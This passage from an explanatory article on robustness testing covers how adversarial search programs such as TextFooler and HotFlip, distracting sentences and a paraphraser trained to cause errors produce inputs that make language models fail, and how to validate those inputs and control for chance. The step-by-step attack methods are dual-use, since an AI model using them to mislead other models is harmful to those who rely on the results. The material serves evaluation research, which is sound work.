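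If a model still scores well with only a quarter of the picture left, the result is harder to interpret. The object may still be visible, or the model may infer it from its surroundings, such as a baseball glove from a baseball field. The benchmark counts the answer as correct either way, so readers can't tell from the score which happened.

Lan and colleagues separated these cases by editing the object in images from POPE questions whose right answer was "yes". When they blacked out a rectangle around the object, Qwen3-VL-32B still answered "yes" 74% of the time, which could be a reasonable guess from the scene. They also had an image generator replace the object with an unrelated one, which should change the answer to "no". Six models still answered "yes" between 27% and 63% of the time. Some of those answers may be right if the picture contains a second object of the same kind, but these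 results are much stronger evidence of a fault in the models than the blacked-out scores.

Lan and colleagues also allowed "unknown" as an answer on POPE, but the models rarely gave it when the picture was missing or mostly hidden. With no picture at all, six of the seven models never answered "unknown", and InternVL3-8B did so 11% of the time. With three quarters of the picture black, no model did so more than 9% of the time. Under heavy visual noise, however, Qwen3-VL-32B and Gemma-3-12B answered "unknown" about 80% of the time. So at least those two can use the option, but they do not use it reliably when the evidence is missing.

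### Altered evidence in scientific work

When a model works through a long task, one false figure can affect every later step. Lyu, Ma and colleagues (2026) tested this in *The Marathon of Scientific Reasoning* using scientific agents, which are language models that solve a problem over several turns and can use tools. They divided 620 problems in biology, chemistry, mathematics and physics into tasks of 3 to 13 linked turns, and ran each agent on the original task and on a version with one alteration. The eight models included GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro.

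Altering the data or statistics in a task lowered accuracy, which requires the right final answer and valid working, by 34 to 53 percentage points, depending on the model. It lowered progress, the share of turns in which the agent completes the step it was given, by only 1 to 4 points, so a user who checked only whether each step was completed would have missed nearly all of the decline.

The accuracy figures need careful interpretation because Lyu and colleagues graded the altered runs against the original answer. An agent that calculated correctly from the false data failed. To pass, it had to notice that something was wrong and recover the original result. That is fair if other evidence in the task contradicts the altered figure; otherwise, the altered task is an invalid mutant.

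In 58% of the failures caused by altered data, the first visible error came at least two turns after the alteration. Across all 13 kinds of alteration, 83% of the failures that spread beyond the turn where they began were still present at the end.

Higher accuracy on the original tasks did not guarantee better resistance to false premises. GPT-5.6 solved 96.4% of one set of tasks and Claude Opus 5 solved 89.1%. After Lyu and colleagues added a false scientific premise, GPT-5.6's score fell by 31 points and Claude Opus 5's fell by 17, which left Claude ahead.

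Large models can sometimes recover from an error in their working. *Fragile Thoughts* (2026) inserted mathematical mistakes into the written steps of a solution. Accuracy fell by 56% for the small model Gemma 3 4B but by only 7% for GPT 5.2 and 3% for Qwen3-235B. Lyu and colleagues' agents did much worse than these large models on a similar test, losing an average of 59 points when an intermediate statement contradicted earlier results. The difference may be due to easier tasks in *Fragile Thoughts*, where the large models solved nearly all of the unaltered problems, and to stricter grading by Lyu and colleagues, who also required valid working.

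## Searching for the worst mutant, and whether people accept it

To write a contrast set, a person has to guess which edit will expose a flaw in the model. A search program instead makes a mutant, runs the model on it, and uses the result to choose the next edit. It can find failures that random mutation would almost never find. But if it looks only for changed answers, it will also find mutants for which the new answer is correct.

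### The four parts of a search

Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020), in *TextAttack*, split 16 published search programs for text into four interchangeable parts:

- The goal defines success. Usually it is any wrong label, but for a translation program it could be a translation that shares no words with the original one.
- The allowed changes are the mutation operators, such as replacing a word with a synonym.
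- The constraints reject mutants that look invalid, for example because too many words have changed.
- The search method decides which mutants to try next.

Random mutation also needs allowed changes and constraints, but it has no goal. The table shows the other parts for four of the programs, which all have the same goal, a wrong label.

| Program | Allowed changes | Main constraints | Search method |
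|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | Near-synonyms | Same part of speech, similar word and sentence | Most important words first |
| Genetic search | Near-synonyms | Similar word, plausible wording, limited share of words changed | Combine the best mutants and alter them again |
| DeepWordBug | Letter edits | Few edits | Most important words first |
| HotFlip, word version | Words picked by gradient | Same part of speech, similar word, few words changed | Keep several of the best mutants at each step |

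In one example from the paper, TextFooler replaced "perfect" with "spotless" in "Perfect performance by the actor". A sentiment model built on BERT classified the seed as positive with 99% confidence and the mutant as negative with 100% confidence.

### TextFooler on one film review

*Is BERT Really Robust?* (Jin, Jin and colleagues, 2019) introduced TextFooler, which is designed to work without access to a model's internals and needs only the model's label and its confidence in each possible label. One of the paper's seeds is the sentence "The characters, cast in impossibly contrived situations, are totally estranged from reality." The steps below come from the paper, but the confidence figures are made up. Suppose the model is 0.90 confident that the review is negative.

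1. **Rank the words by importance.** The program deletes each word in turn and records how far the confidence falls. Without "situations" it is 0.70, so that word scores 0.20. If a deletion changes the label, the program adds the rise in confidence for the new label. Without "contrived", confidence in "negative" falls from 0.90 to 0.45 and confidence in "positive" rises from 0.10 to 0.55, so the word scores 0.45 + 0.45 = 0.90. Words such as "the" and "in" drop out of the list.
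2. **Propose synonyms.** For the top word, "contrived", the program collects up to 50 near neighbours from a map of word meanings, in which synonyms lie close together and opposites far apart.
3. **Filter them.** It discards words of a different part of speech. It also discards any word that makes the whole sentence too dissimilar, as measured by a separate neural network.
4. **Keep the most damaging one.** If any remaining candidate changes the label, the program picks the one that leaves the sentence most similar to the seed, and stops. Otherwise it keeps the candidate that lowers the confidence most, here "engineered" at 0.74, and moves on to the next word.

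Replacing "situations" with "circumstances" then lowers the confidence to 0.58. Replacing "totally" with "fully" lowers it to 0.45, and the label changes to "positive". A reader would still call the review negative, because it criticizes the film for having characters in "impossibly engineered circumstances" who are "fully estranged from reality".

On 1,000 sentences from film reviews, TextFooler cut BERT's accuracy from 86.0% to 11.5%. It changed 17% of the words and ran the model 166 times per sentence on average. When Jin and colleagues had it replace the same share of words, but chosen at random instead of by importance, accuracy fell only to 68.3%. TextFooler still picked the most damaging synonym for each word in this test, so purely random mutation would probably have done even less harm.

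The mutants often fooled only the model used in the search. Two older networks correctly labelled about 85% of the long film reviews that had fooled BERT. A fair comparison between models therefore needs a separate search on each, because reusing one model's mutants puts that model at a disadvantage.

### Using gradients to pick the change

*HotFlip* (Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues, 2017) avoids most of these trial runs by using the model's internal calculations. Neural networks learn by reducing their loss, a number that measures how far an output is from the right answer. HotFlip computes the gradient, which is the rate at which the loss would change if each input number changed slightly, and uses it to find the letter whose replacement should raise the loss most.

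The network in their main experiment receives each character as a list of zeros with a single 1, whose position identifies the letter. Replacing letter *a* with letter *b* moves the 1, so the estimated change in the loss is

change in loss ≈ g(b) − g(a)

where g(a) and g(b) are the gradients at the two positions. A single forward and backward pass through the network supplies this estimate for every possible replacement. With 200 characters and an alphabet of 70 symbols, testing each replacement separately would take 200 × 69 = 13,800 runs. The estimate is reliable only for small changes, and swapping a letter is a large one. HotFlip therefore keeps the ten most promising mutants at each step and calculates new gradients for them.

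In a news item about the 100th birthday of Soweto, changing "mood" to "mooP" changed the model's label from "World" to "Sci/Tech". HotFlip succeeded on more than 90% of the test items, even when success required the model to be at least 90% confident in its wrong answer. The mutations barely affected people. When Ebrahimi and colleagues gave crowd workers 600 news items, half of them mutated, the workers' median accuracy was 87.5% on the seeds and 85.7% on the mutants. One reason is that a mutation could not turn a word into another known word, so "past" could not become "pest".

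Whole words were much harder to replace. Under strict limits on similarity and grammar, HotFlip's word version found only 41 mutants with one or two changed words, covering 2% of the reviews the model had labelled correctly. Testers also can't use HotFlip directly on a commercial model that returns only text, because computing the gradient requires the model's parameters.

Gradient search works on images too. *DeepXplore*, by Pei, Cao and colleagues (2017), runs several networks trained for the same task on one picture and changes the picture until one network disagrees with the others, so the tester doesn't need to know the correct answer. An unrestricted gradient search would alter every pixel, so the tool allows only describable changes, such as darkening the whole picture or placing black rectangles on it. The search also favors pictures that activate parts of the networks that earlier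 tests left inactive. It can't find faults that all the networks share, and networks trained on similar data probably share many.

### Sentences that distract

Jia and Liang (2017), in *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems*, left the seed's wording alone and added a sentence to the end of the passage. They used SQuAD, the set of questions about Wikipedia passages. The new sentence resembles an answer to the question but is about something else. They made it in four steps:

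1. Change the question's names, numbers, nouns and adjectives. "What ABC division handles domestic television distribution?" becomes a question about NBC and foreign television.
2. Choose a false answer of the right type from a fixed list, here "Central Park".
3. Combine the two into a statement: "The NBC division of Central Park handles foreign television distribution."
4. Have five crowd workers correct the English, and three others remove any sentence that is ungrammatical or contradicts the right answer.

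The program then tried up to five approved sentences for each question and kept the one that led to the worst answer. The average score of 16 models, which measures word overlap with the correct answer from 0 to 100, fell from 75.4 to 36.4. Searching for the worst sentence caused only part of this drop. One of the better models fell from 80.0 to 46.9 with one approved sentence chosen at random, and to 34.2 with the worst of up to five.

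Jia and Liang also gave the mutants to people, who scored 92.6 on the seeds, 89.2 with a random sentence added and 79.5 with the worst one. Much of the drop to 79.5 comes from the scoring. Different groups of crowd workers answered each version of a question, and the worst result counted. If each group answers 5% of questions wrongly for reasons unrelated to the added sentence, at least one of five groups will be wrong on about 23% of questions (1 − 0.95⁵). The fair comparison for a model's worst-of-five score is therefore people's worst-of-five score, not their average.

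Those reading systems are obsolete, but irrelevant sentences could still mislead reasoning models in 2025. Rajeev, Ramamurthy and colleagues (2025), in *Cats Confuse Reasoning LLM*, searched for short remarks that lead to wrong answers when added to any mathematics problem. They ran the search on a cheaper model, DeepSeek V3, and then tested the remarks they found on the reasoning model DeepSeek R1. Adding the remark that cats sleep for most of their lives more than doubled the chance of a wrong answer. A fact about cats clearly doesn't belong in the calculation, so these mutants avoid the ambiguity of the five small kiwis in GSM-Symbolic. A doubled error rate can still be low if the model rarely failed before.

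### A paraphraser trained to cause errors

The programs described so far start a new search for each seed or each phrase. In Hallucination-R1, Yu and colleagues instead trained a language model with three billion parameters to write factual questions in ways that lead other models astray. During training, each rewording received points:

- A judge model, DeepSeek-V3, compared it with the seed. A rewording with a different meaning scored zero, and one with the same meaning earned one point.
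- It earned up to about one more point for differing from other rewordings of the same question.
- A small answering model then tried the new question. An answer that only partly matched the right one added one point, and a wrong answer added two. If the answer was still right, the total was reset to zero.

A rewording that earned 1 point for faithfulness, 0.5 for variety and 2 for producing a wrong answer would score 3.5. Training used about 7,000 questions that the answering model had got right in their original form.

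Yu and colleagues then tested each of eight models on questions it had answered correctly. The table gives the percentage of these seed questions that the model failed with one rewording and with the worst of five. A failure counted only if the judge accepted the rewording. PopQA contains factual questions about people, places and works, and TruthfulQA contains questions that people often answer with a misconception.

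| Model | PopQA: one | PopQA: worst of five | TruthfulQA: one | TruthfulQA: worst of five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 37.6 | 82.2 | 48.0 | 87.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 36.5 | 80.9 | 55.1 | 87.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 49.8 | 65.4 | 41.9 | 55.2 |
| GPT-5 | 8.3 | 17.6 | 6.2 | 14.6 |

GPT-5, which OpenAI has since replaced, was much more consistent than the others, but it still failed at least one of five rewordings for about one in six of the PopQA questions it had answered correctly. Its failures were concentrated on certain questions. If it had failed each rewording independently 8.3% of the time, it would have failed at least one rewording for about 35% of those questions.

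Comparisons between the models are less certain, because each model was tested on different seeds. Qwen2.5-3B answered only 12% of the PopQA questions correctly, compared with 69% for GPT-5. Some of the smaller model's correct answers were probably lucky guesses, which any rewording could turn into wrong answers. The rewordings are also unlike most people's questions, since the paraphraser's instructions suggested double negatives, nested clauses and archaic language. The results show how often a deliberate search finds a failure, and a typical user would meet far fewer of these failures.

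It is unclear how much the special training helped. Given the same instructions but no special training, DeepSeek-V3 reworded TruthfulQA questions in ways that made Qwen2.5-7B fail in 50.8% of cases with one attempt and 84.5% with five. The trained paraphraser's rates were 45.5% and 85.8%, so the training brought a small model roughly level with a far larger one. But DeepSeek-V3 also judged whether the rewordings kept the original meaning, and it may have been lenient towards its own.

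### Why a search collects invalid mutants

Suppose 50 of 1,000 mutants are invalid because the edit changed the right answer. A good model fails on 19 of the 950 valid mutants, or 2%. It also correctly changes its answer on 45 of the 50 invalid ones, but the tester uses the old answer key and counts these as failures. Invalid mutants are 5% of the total but account for 45 of the 64 recorded failures, or about 70%. If a better model fails on only 0.5% of the valid mutants, the invalid share of its recorded failures rises to about 90%.

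A search makes this worse because it continues only from the mutants that come closest to changing the answer. Replacing "wonderful" with "terrible" is a very effective way to turn a positive label negative. Only the constraints prevent this swap, and they are usually rough numerical measures of similarity.

A synonym program can go badly wrong even without a search. In *Rubric-Conditioned LLM Grading*, Deng, Farber and colleagues (2026) had Qwen 2.5-72B grade short science answers by school pupils, then mutated the answers and had the model grade them again. Random synonym swaps reduced its agreement with the expert grades more than typos, scanning errors or paraphrases did.

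Deng and colleagues examined two answers that the model had accepted before the swap and rejected afterwards. In one, the pupil was asked what happens when a switch closes and wrote "The motor will go on." The synonym program turned this into "The alarm will go off." The circuit had no alarm, so the model correctly rejected the new answer. In the other, an explanation of why topaz is the hardest mineral became nearly unreadable, with phrases like "none others them same materials". The model rejected it too, though it wrongly stated that the pupil had named quartz. Neither mutant was a fair test of whether the grader accepts different wording. Two cases can't show how common such mutants were, but they make the large drop for synonyms weak evidence against the grader.

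### Stricter rules for synonyms

*Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* (Morris, Lifland and colleagues, 2020), from the team behind TextAttack, measured how often the published searches break their own rules. It examined TextFooler and the genetic search on film and business reviews. For each combination of program and dataset, crowd workers rated 100 successful mutants, with ten ratings per mutant. The workers saw the seed and the mutant side by side and rated the statement "The changes between these two passages preserve the original meaning" from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree).

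TextFooler's mutants averaged 3.28 and the genetic search's averaged 2.70, both well below 4, which means "agree". One mutant changed a director's "riveting and surprisingly romantic ride" to a "baffling and surprisingly sappy motorbike". A grammar checker found more errors in the mutant than in the seed for 50% of TextFooler's mutants and 32% of the genetic search's. Many were errors that people rarely make, such as "a grates, lanky flick".

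Jin and colleagues had reported much better results from their check of 100 film-review mutants. Their two judges rated similarity at 0.91 on a scale from 0 to 1, and people gave a seed and its mutant the same label 92% of the time. The wording of the question probably explains part of the difference. Jin and colleagues asked whether the two sentences were similar, and Morris and colleagues point out that people call sentences similar when they share most of their words, even if the meaning has changed.

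Morris and colleagues then kept TextFooler's search method but tightened its constraints. They used human ratings to set new minimum similarities for words and sentences, and rejected any change that introduced a grammatical error. The table shows the results for BERT. Success is the share of attempted seeds for which the search found a mutant that BERT mislabeled.

| Dataset | Success: original rules | Success: strict rules | Meaning kept: original | Meaning kept: strict |
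|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews, long | 85.0% | 13.9% | 3.41 | 4.06 |
| Business reviews | 93.2% | 5.3% | 3.05 | 3.94 |
| Film reviews, one sentence | 86.6% | 10.6% | 3.37 | 4.18 |
| Sentence pairs, SNLI | 94.5% | 7.2% | Not rated | Not rated |
| Sentence pairs, MultiNLI | 95.1% | 14.8% | Not rated | Not rated |

Nearly all of the change came from the similarity rules. When the researchers removed the word-similarity rule, the success rate on business reviews went from 5.3% back up to 74.6%. Removing the grammar check raised it only to 5.8%.

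Both sets of figures differ from the true rate of valid failures, because the original rules admit many mutants that have lost their meaning, while strict rules also exclude good paraphrases that use less closely related words. For single-word synonyms, the true rate probably lies between the two columns, and nearer to the lower one if "valid" means that the mutant keeps the whole meaning.

Separating the four parts also showed that TextFooler's higher success rate than the earlier genetic search, reported by Jin and colleagues, came from its looser constraints rather than a better search method. Under identical constraints, the genetic search was slightly more successful, at 95.0% against 91.1% with the original rules and 12.0% against 10.6% with the strict ones. But TextFooler needed far fewer model runs. With the original rules, it ran the model 77 times per sentence, compared with more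 than 3,200 for the genetic search.

### What readers make of the mutants

The largest reader study, *How do humans perceive adversarial text?* (Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy, 2023), tested nine search programs that replace words, using a small relative of BERT trained to label film and business reviews. Then 378 adults answered an online questionnaire, about half of them recruited through the paid survey platform Prolific and the rest through advertisements. Each first read five mutants mixed with five unrelated seeds, one text at a time, labelling every text positive or negative and saying whether they thought a computer had altered it. Later they saw four more mutants, first alone and then beside their seeds.

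Readers gave the right label to 88.8% of the seeds but only 71.9% of the mutants. The programs differed greatly, mostly because they get their replacement words from different sources.

| Source of the new words | Programs | Readers gave the seed's label |
|---|---|---|
| Map with synonyms close together and opposites far apart | IGA, Kuleshov, TextFooler, FGA | 87.5%, 86.8%, 85.9%, 84.2% |
| Database of word meanings | PWWS, PSO | 74.8%, 63.5% |
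| Language model that fills a gap | BERT-Attack, BAE, CLARE | 71.1%, 55.4%, 55.4% |

The four programs in the first row were not significantly worse than the seeds. The weakest programs fill gaps with a language model, which produces words that fit the context but may reverse the meaning. For example, both "superb" and "dreadful" fit "The acting was ...". With two possible labels, 55.4% is barely better than guessing, so failures on mutants from BAE and CLARE are very poor evidence about a model.

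TextFooler did well in this study and badly in the one by Morris and colleagues, but the two results are compatible because a review can lose much of its meaning and still be clearly hostile. When Dyrmishi and colleagues also showed readers the seed, the readers rated how well TextFooler had preserved its meaning at only 2.47 on a scale of 1 to 4. Many of these mutants are still valid if the expected relation is "same label", but most would be invalid for a task that depends on the details, such as answering a question about the review.

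Each program received about 210 labels, so a score of 86% has a margin of error of about five points. Some of TextFooler's mutants may therefore have changed the label without the study detecting a decline.

Readers thought a computer had altered 60% of the mutants and 21% of the seeds. Such suspicion matters less in a stress test than in an attempt to deceive human readers, because a clumsy sentence can still have a clear right answer. The number of changed words had no measurable effect on whether readers gave the right label.

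### What survives human filtering

In *Adversarial GLUE*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2021) used people to filter mutants on a large scale. They started from five standard language tasks, including judging sentiment, recognising duplicate questions and deciding whether one sentence follows from another. Search programs produced mutants with typos, synonyms and changed sentence structures. Crowd workers had to get at least 85% of their answers right in a training round for each task. Five of them then labelled each remaining mutant, which stayed in the benchmark, AdvGLUE, only if at least four chose the seed's label.

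Only about 10% of the mutants survived filtering. Automatic rules removed 60% to 80% before anyone read them, either because the mutants did not mislead three different models or because more than 15% of the words had changed. Of the mutants that people read, 30% to 40% were removed because the annotators disagreed and 20% to 30% because the label had changed, which left a third to a half as acceptable. Wang and colleagues therefore overstate the problem when they conclude that around 90% of the mutants had changed their meaning or confused the annotators.

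Typo mutants passed filtering more often than synonym swaps. On one set of sentence pairs, filtering removed 87% of the successful typo mutants and 98% of those from TextFooler, which swaps in synonyms. Some mutants that passed are still odd. In one pair of duplicate questions, people who had "influenced" your life became people who had "infected" it, and the annotators still considered the questions equivalent.

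The mutants that survived filtering exposed weaknesses in the models of the time. On synonym swaps like TextFooler's, a large version of BERT scored 42.0% and DeBERTa, the best model overall, scored 65.1%. On typos, they scored 32.0% and 74.9%. A randomly chosen annotator agreed with the majority on 85% to 92% of the filtered mutants, depending on the task. Wang and colleagues kept only mutants that had fooled several models and on which people agreed, so the results exaggerate the gap between models and people. The benchmark is good evidence that models fail on valid mutants, but its scores do not estimate how often this happens.

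### Can a program replace the readers?

People can't filter mutants fast enough for a search that tries hundreds per seed, so the programs rely on automatic checks. Grammar checkers are a poor substitute for human judgment. In Dyrmishi and colleagues' study, LanguageTool found errors in 17.7% of the mutants, whereas people reported new errors in 40.6%. As the number of changed words increased, LanguageTool found more errors but people reported fewer. A numerical similarity score is more useful, but the strict constraints worked only because Morris and colleagues had set the thresholds using human ratings.

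Researchers now usually use language models to judge whether a rewording keeps the original meaning. Yu and colleagues compared three models with people on rewordings of TruthfulQA questions. DeepSeek-V3 accepted 87.5% of the rewordings, Qwen3-235B 85.8% and Kimi-K2 83.7%. For the human comparison, at least three graduate students judged each of 500 rewordings of 100 questions by majority vote. They accepted 83% of the first rewordings.

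These totals are close, but the judges and the students may not have accepted the same rewordings. Suppose a judge and a group of students each accept 85% of rewordings at random. Their totals would match, and they would agree on about 75% of cases (0.85² + 0.15²), but the judge would catch only 15% of the rewordings that the students reject. To rule this out, Yu and colleagues would need to report agreement for each item.

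Even a small difference in strictness between DeepSeek-V3 and people could matter for the best models. If DeepSeek-V3's acceptance rate were 4.5 points higher than people's, and GPT-5 changed its answer on most of the extra rewordings, those rewordings could explain much of GPT-5's 6.2% failure rate on TruthfulQA. The 4.5-point difference could also be due to chance, since there were only 100 questions, and it is too small to explain the weaker models' failure rates of 40% to 55%.

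People are an imperfect standard too. When ten crowd workers rated the same mutant for Morris and colleagues, only about five chose the most common of the five possible answers. The most informative check would have several readers judge only the mutants that caused failures, because invalid mutants are more common among them. A random sample of all mutants, like the one the graduate students read, can contain very few invalid mutants even when a large share of those that caused failures are invalid.

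## Telling fragility from chance and from scoring errors

Even when every reader accepts a mutant, a changed answer does not prove that the mutation caused the change. A language model assigns a probability to each possible next token, and the program running it usually picks one at random according to those probabilities, so repeating a question can produce different answers. A setting called temperature controls how often the program picks less likely tokens. At zero, it should always pick the most likely token, but according to the *Phi-4-reasoning Technical Report* (2025), answers from larger models can vary even then. A scoring program can also cause a false alarm by rejecting a correct answer written in an unexpected form.

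### Repeating the unchanged seed

To allow for chance, a tester has to run the unchanged seed as often as the mutants. Suppose the tester runs three seeds, and one mutant of each, 20 times apiece. The last column shows how often running a seed and its mutant just once each would give a right answer for the seed and a wrong one for the mutant.

| Question | Seed correct | Mutant correct | Chance of a flip in single runs |
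|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 of 20 | 20 of 20 | 0% |
| B | 12 of 20 | 12 of 20 | 24% |
| C | 20 of 20 | 8 of 20 | 60% |

With single runs, B and C can look the same. The repeated runs show that the mutation hurt the model's performance on C but made no difference on B, which the model often got wrong even without the mutation.

The same control works for a whole benchmark. In the earlier example of 200 seeds, the model had 85% accuracy and a flip rate of 16.5%. Suppose it always answers 150 of the seeds correctly, never answers 10 correctly, and is right half the time on the other 40. An average run then gives 170 correct answers. If the tester runs the seeds again, about ten of those 170 become wrong and about ten wrong answers become right. Accuracy stays the same, but the flip rate is 5.9% (10/170), so more than a third of the original 16.5% would have occurred without any mutation.

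A paired comparison matches each seed with its own mutant, so differences in difficulty between seeds do not obscure the mutation's effect. If each is run once, only the seeds whose result changed provide evidence of an effect. In the example, 28 answers went from right to wrong and eight from wrong to right. If the mutation had no effect, both directions would be equally likely, and a split at least this uneven would occur in about one in 800 tests.

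This calculation is called McNemar's test. Romanou and colleagues used it to compare Claude Opus 4.5's answers with and without written working on 83,870 questions. Working corrected 3,413 answers and spoiled 1,454. The net gain was only 2.3 percentage points, but the split was far too uneven to be chance. The test detects only a net change, so if a mutation spoils as many answers as it corrects, the tester has to compare the flip rate with the rate across repeated runs with different seeds.

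### How much scores vary by chance

Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025), in *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, measured this variation in nine small reasoning models. They ran each model 20 times on competition mathematics problems, changing only the random seed, the number that starts the program's random draws, and reported standard deviations of 5 to 15 percentage points. The upper figure is more likely the gap between a model's best and worst runs. Even if a model had an independent 50% chance of solving each of the 30 problems in AIME 2024, the standard deviation would be only about nine points, and none in their main results exceeds that.

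One model with 1.5 billion parameters averaged 28.7% on AIME 2024, with a standard deviation of 4.8 points across runs. If a tester ran the original questions once and the mutated ones once, the difference between the two scores would have a standard deviation of 6.8 points (4.8 × √2), so a 13-point drop could be chance. With ten runs of each, the standard deviation of the difference between the averages falls to 2.1 points, and a drop of about four points would probably not be chance.

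Hochlehnert and colleagues recommend at least ten runs on benchmarks this small. Averaging over slightly fewer can still leave a lot of noise. *Diagnosing On-Policy Self-Distillation for Reasoning Language Models* (2026) reports eight-run averages for each of three random seeds. Qwen3-1.7B averaged 20.4%, 21.7% and 27.1% on HMMT 2025, another school mathematics competition. Its averages across four competitions varied less, from 34.0% to 35.3%, so adding problems, like adding runs, reduces the noise.

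A model's score can also depend on the computer that runs it. When Hochlehnert and colleagues ran the same model on five computer clusters, its AIME 2024 score differed by up to eight points, even after averaging over several runs. A tester should therefore run seeds and mutants on the same machines. Lower temperatures made scores more repeatable but also reduced accuracy, so setting the temperature to zero is not an ideal solution.

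### Why the worst of many mutants looks too bad

Suppose a tester gives the model in the 200-seed example ten exact copies of each seed and treats them as mutants. The 150 easy seeds pass all ten times, but each of the 40 uncertain seeds has only a one in 1,024 chance of doing so. Worst-case accuracy is therefore about 75%, ten points below ordinary accuracy, even though the inputs are identical. A fair test compares the worst of ten mutants with the worst of ten repeats of the seed.

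The same bias arises when a tester picks the most harmful of several operators, because the lowest score is usually partly bad luck. If the operators are equally harmful and their scores are independent and normally distributed, the worst of three falls on average 0.85 standard deviations below the true mean, and the worst of ten falls 1.54 below it. For the model with a standard deviation of 4.8 points, the worst of ten harmless operators would appear to lower the score by about seven points.

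A tester can tell fragility from chance by choosing the worst mutant from one batch of runs and measuring it on a new batch. Suppose a model is right 90% of the time on every wording of a question. If a test runs ten wordings once each, at least one will fail in about 65% of tests. But if the tester runs the failing wording another 20 times, the model will get it right about 18 times.

### Brittlebench

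Romanou and colleagues, at Meta, built Brittlebench to measure how much of a model's inconsistency comes from the form of the question. They applied 15 operators to six multiple-choice benchmarks and tested two commercial and six open-weight models. The operators fall into four groups:

- Word-level changes are typos, deleted small words, spaces around punctuation, longer runs of spaces, merged words and split words.
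- Padding puts five quotation marks, spaces or line breaks at each end of the question.
- Augmentation adds a persona, an emotional phrase or an explanatory paraphrase.
- Paraphrasing changes the words, the grammar or both freely.

Some of these changes are severe. The typo operator gives each word a 50% chance of an error.

The headline results use the operator in each group that lowered accuracy most. The table shows each of those drops beside the average drop for the whole group, calculated from the results for single operators. Figures are in percentage points, and a minus sign means accuracy rose.

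| Group | Claude Opus 4.5: worst | Claude Opus 4.5: average | GPT-5: worst | GPT-5: average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word level (six operators) | 6.49 | 3.2 | 9.32 | 5.5 |
| Padding (three) | 1.87 | −0.2 | 0.77 | 0.0 |
| Augmentation (three) | 1.56 | 1.0 | 4.75 | 4.3 |
| Paraphrasing (three) | 0.38 | 0.1 | 5.66 | 5.0 |

Taking the worst result in each group roughly doubles Claude's word-level drop and favours the groups with three operators over the group with six. Still, chance can't explain drops of six or nine points on benchmarks with thousands of questions in total, but Claude's 0.38-point drop for paraphrasing is not evidence of an effect.

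Every operator except the padding ones lowered GPT-5's score by at least 3.5 points, including spaces around punctuation, which lowered no other model's score by more than 1.1. GPT-5 may be sensitive to almost any change except at the edges of the prompt, but a difference in settings between batches of runs could produce the same pattern. Repeating the seeds in each batch would show which explanation is right.

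The comparison between the two commercial models is also uneven, because Romanou and colleagues ran GPT-5 with minimal reasoning to save computation. More reasoning might not have helped much. In a separate experiment on three word-level operators, Claude's average drop shrank only from 2.79 to 2.38 points when it wrote out its reasoning.

#### Splitting the variance

Romanou and colleagues also calculate a brittleness score. Here is a made-up example with four questions, each in four versions.

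| Question | Seed | Typos | Line breaks | Paraphrase | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Right | Right | Right | Right | 1 |
| 2 | Right | Right | Right | Right | 1 |
| 3 | Right | Wrong | Right | Wrong | 0.5 |
| 4 | Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | 0 |

Let pᵢ be the share of versions of question *i* that the model answers correctly. If a right answer counts as 1 and a wrong one as 0, the variance of all the answers has two parts:

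total variance = variance of pᵢ across questions + average of pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)

The first part reflects item difficulty, since some questions are easy and others hard in every version. The second reflects changes between versions of the same question. The brittleness score is the second part divided by the total. In the example, the parts are 0.172 and 0.0625, so the score is 27%. The real scores were around half for most open-weight models and above a quarter for the commercial ones.

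The main limitation is that Romanou and colleagues ran each version only once, so the second part includes run-to-run variation. They acknowledge this and call the score an upper bound on the effect of wording. The bound can be loose. Wording has no effect on the model in the 200-seed example, yet with many versions of each question its brittleness score would be about 39%, because on 40 of the seeds it is right only half the time. Running each version at least twice would let researchers estimate the variation between identical runs as a third part.

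Guessing also raises the score. A model that guessed on every question would score close to 100%, because no question would be consistently easier than another. On GPQA, the set of very hard science questions, over half of the variance came from changes between versions. Romanou and colleagues suggest that the models have similar ability on GPQA, so sensitivity to form now separates them, but guessing on questions they can't solve is at least as likely an explanation.

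#### The validity check and the rankings

Romanou and colleagues count a mutant as valid if it keeps the right answer and all the information needed to find it. GPT-5 judged 2,400 mutants from the four riskiest operators: typos, deleted small words, merged words and split words. All but five passed (99.8%). Some invalid mutants had damaged a phrase such as "greater than".

Three experts also labelled a smaller sample, and the judge agreed with them in 94% of cases. The 6% disagreement rate is about 30 times the judge's rejection rate. Because the judge rejected almost nothing, most of the disagreements were presumably mutants that the experts rejected. The true share of invalid mutants may therefore be several percent, enough to explain part of GPT-5's 9.32-point drop from typos. Invalid mutants can't explain Claude's 6.49-point drop, which came from runs of extra spaces that leave every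 letter in place.

A single operator changed the ranking of the six open-weight models in 63% of cases. This figure counts any change of order, even between two models that are almost tied, and rerunning the seeds would also cause some swaps. The average rank correlation, which is 1 when the order stays the same, better shows how large the changes are. Without solved examples in the prompt, it was 0.91 for spaces around punctuation and 0.63 for added line breaks.

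### Humanity's First Exam

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) combines changed questions with repeated attempts. Google DeepMind released the benchmark in November 2026. It consists of elementary tasks, such as counting the coffee mugs in a picture that have no steam rising from them. Its 544 prompts form 136 families of four. Each family has a seed and three variations that change the wording, objects or layout but keep the underlying logic (Faisal, 2026, *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*), so the right answer can differ within a family. The researchers tested 18 models without web search or code, and sampled each prompt six times.

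The main score is called family pass⁴. A model earns credit for a family only if all 16 answers are correct, four attempts on each of the four prompts. If a model's chances of answering the four prompts correctly are q₁, q₂, q₃ and q₄, its chance of passing the family is

(q₁ × q₂ × q₃ × q₄)⁴

The top five models answered 96% to 98% of single attempts correctly but averaged 85.8% on the family score. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra did best with 92.4%. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon scored 80.5%, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 73.7%, and the weakest model scored 18.6%.

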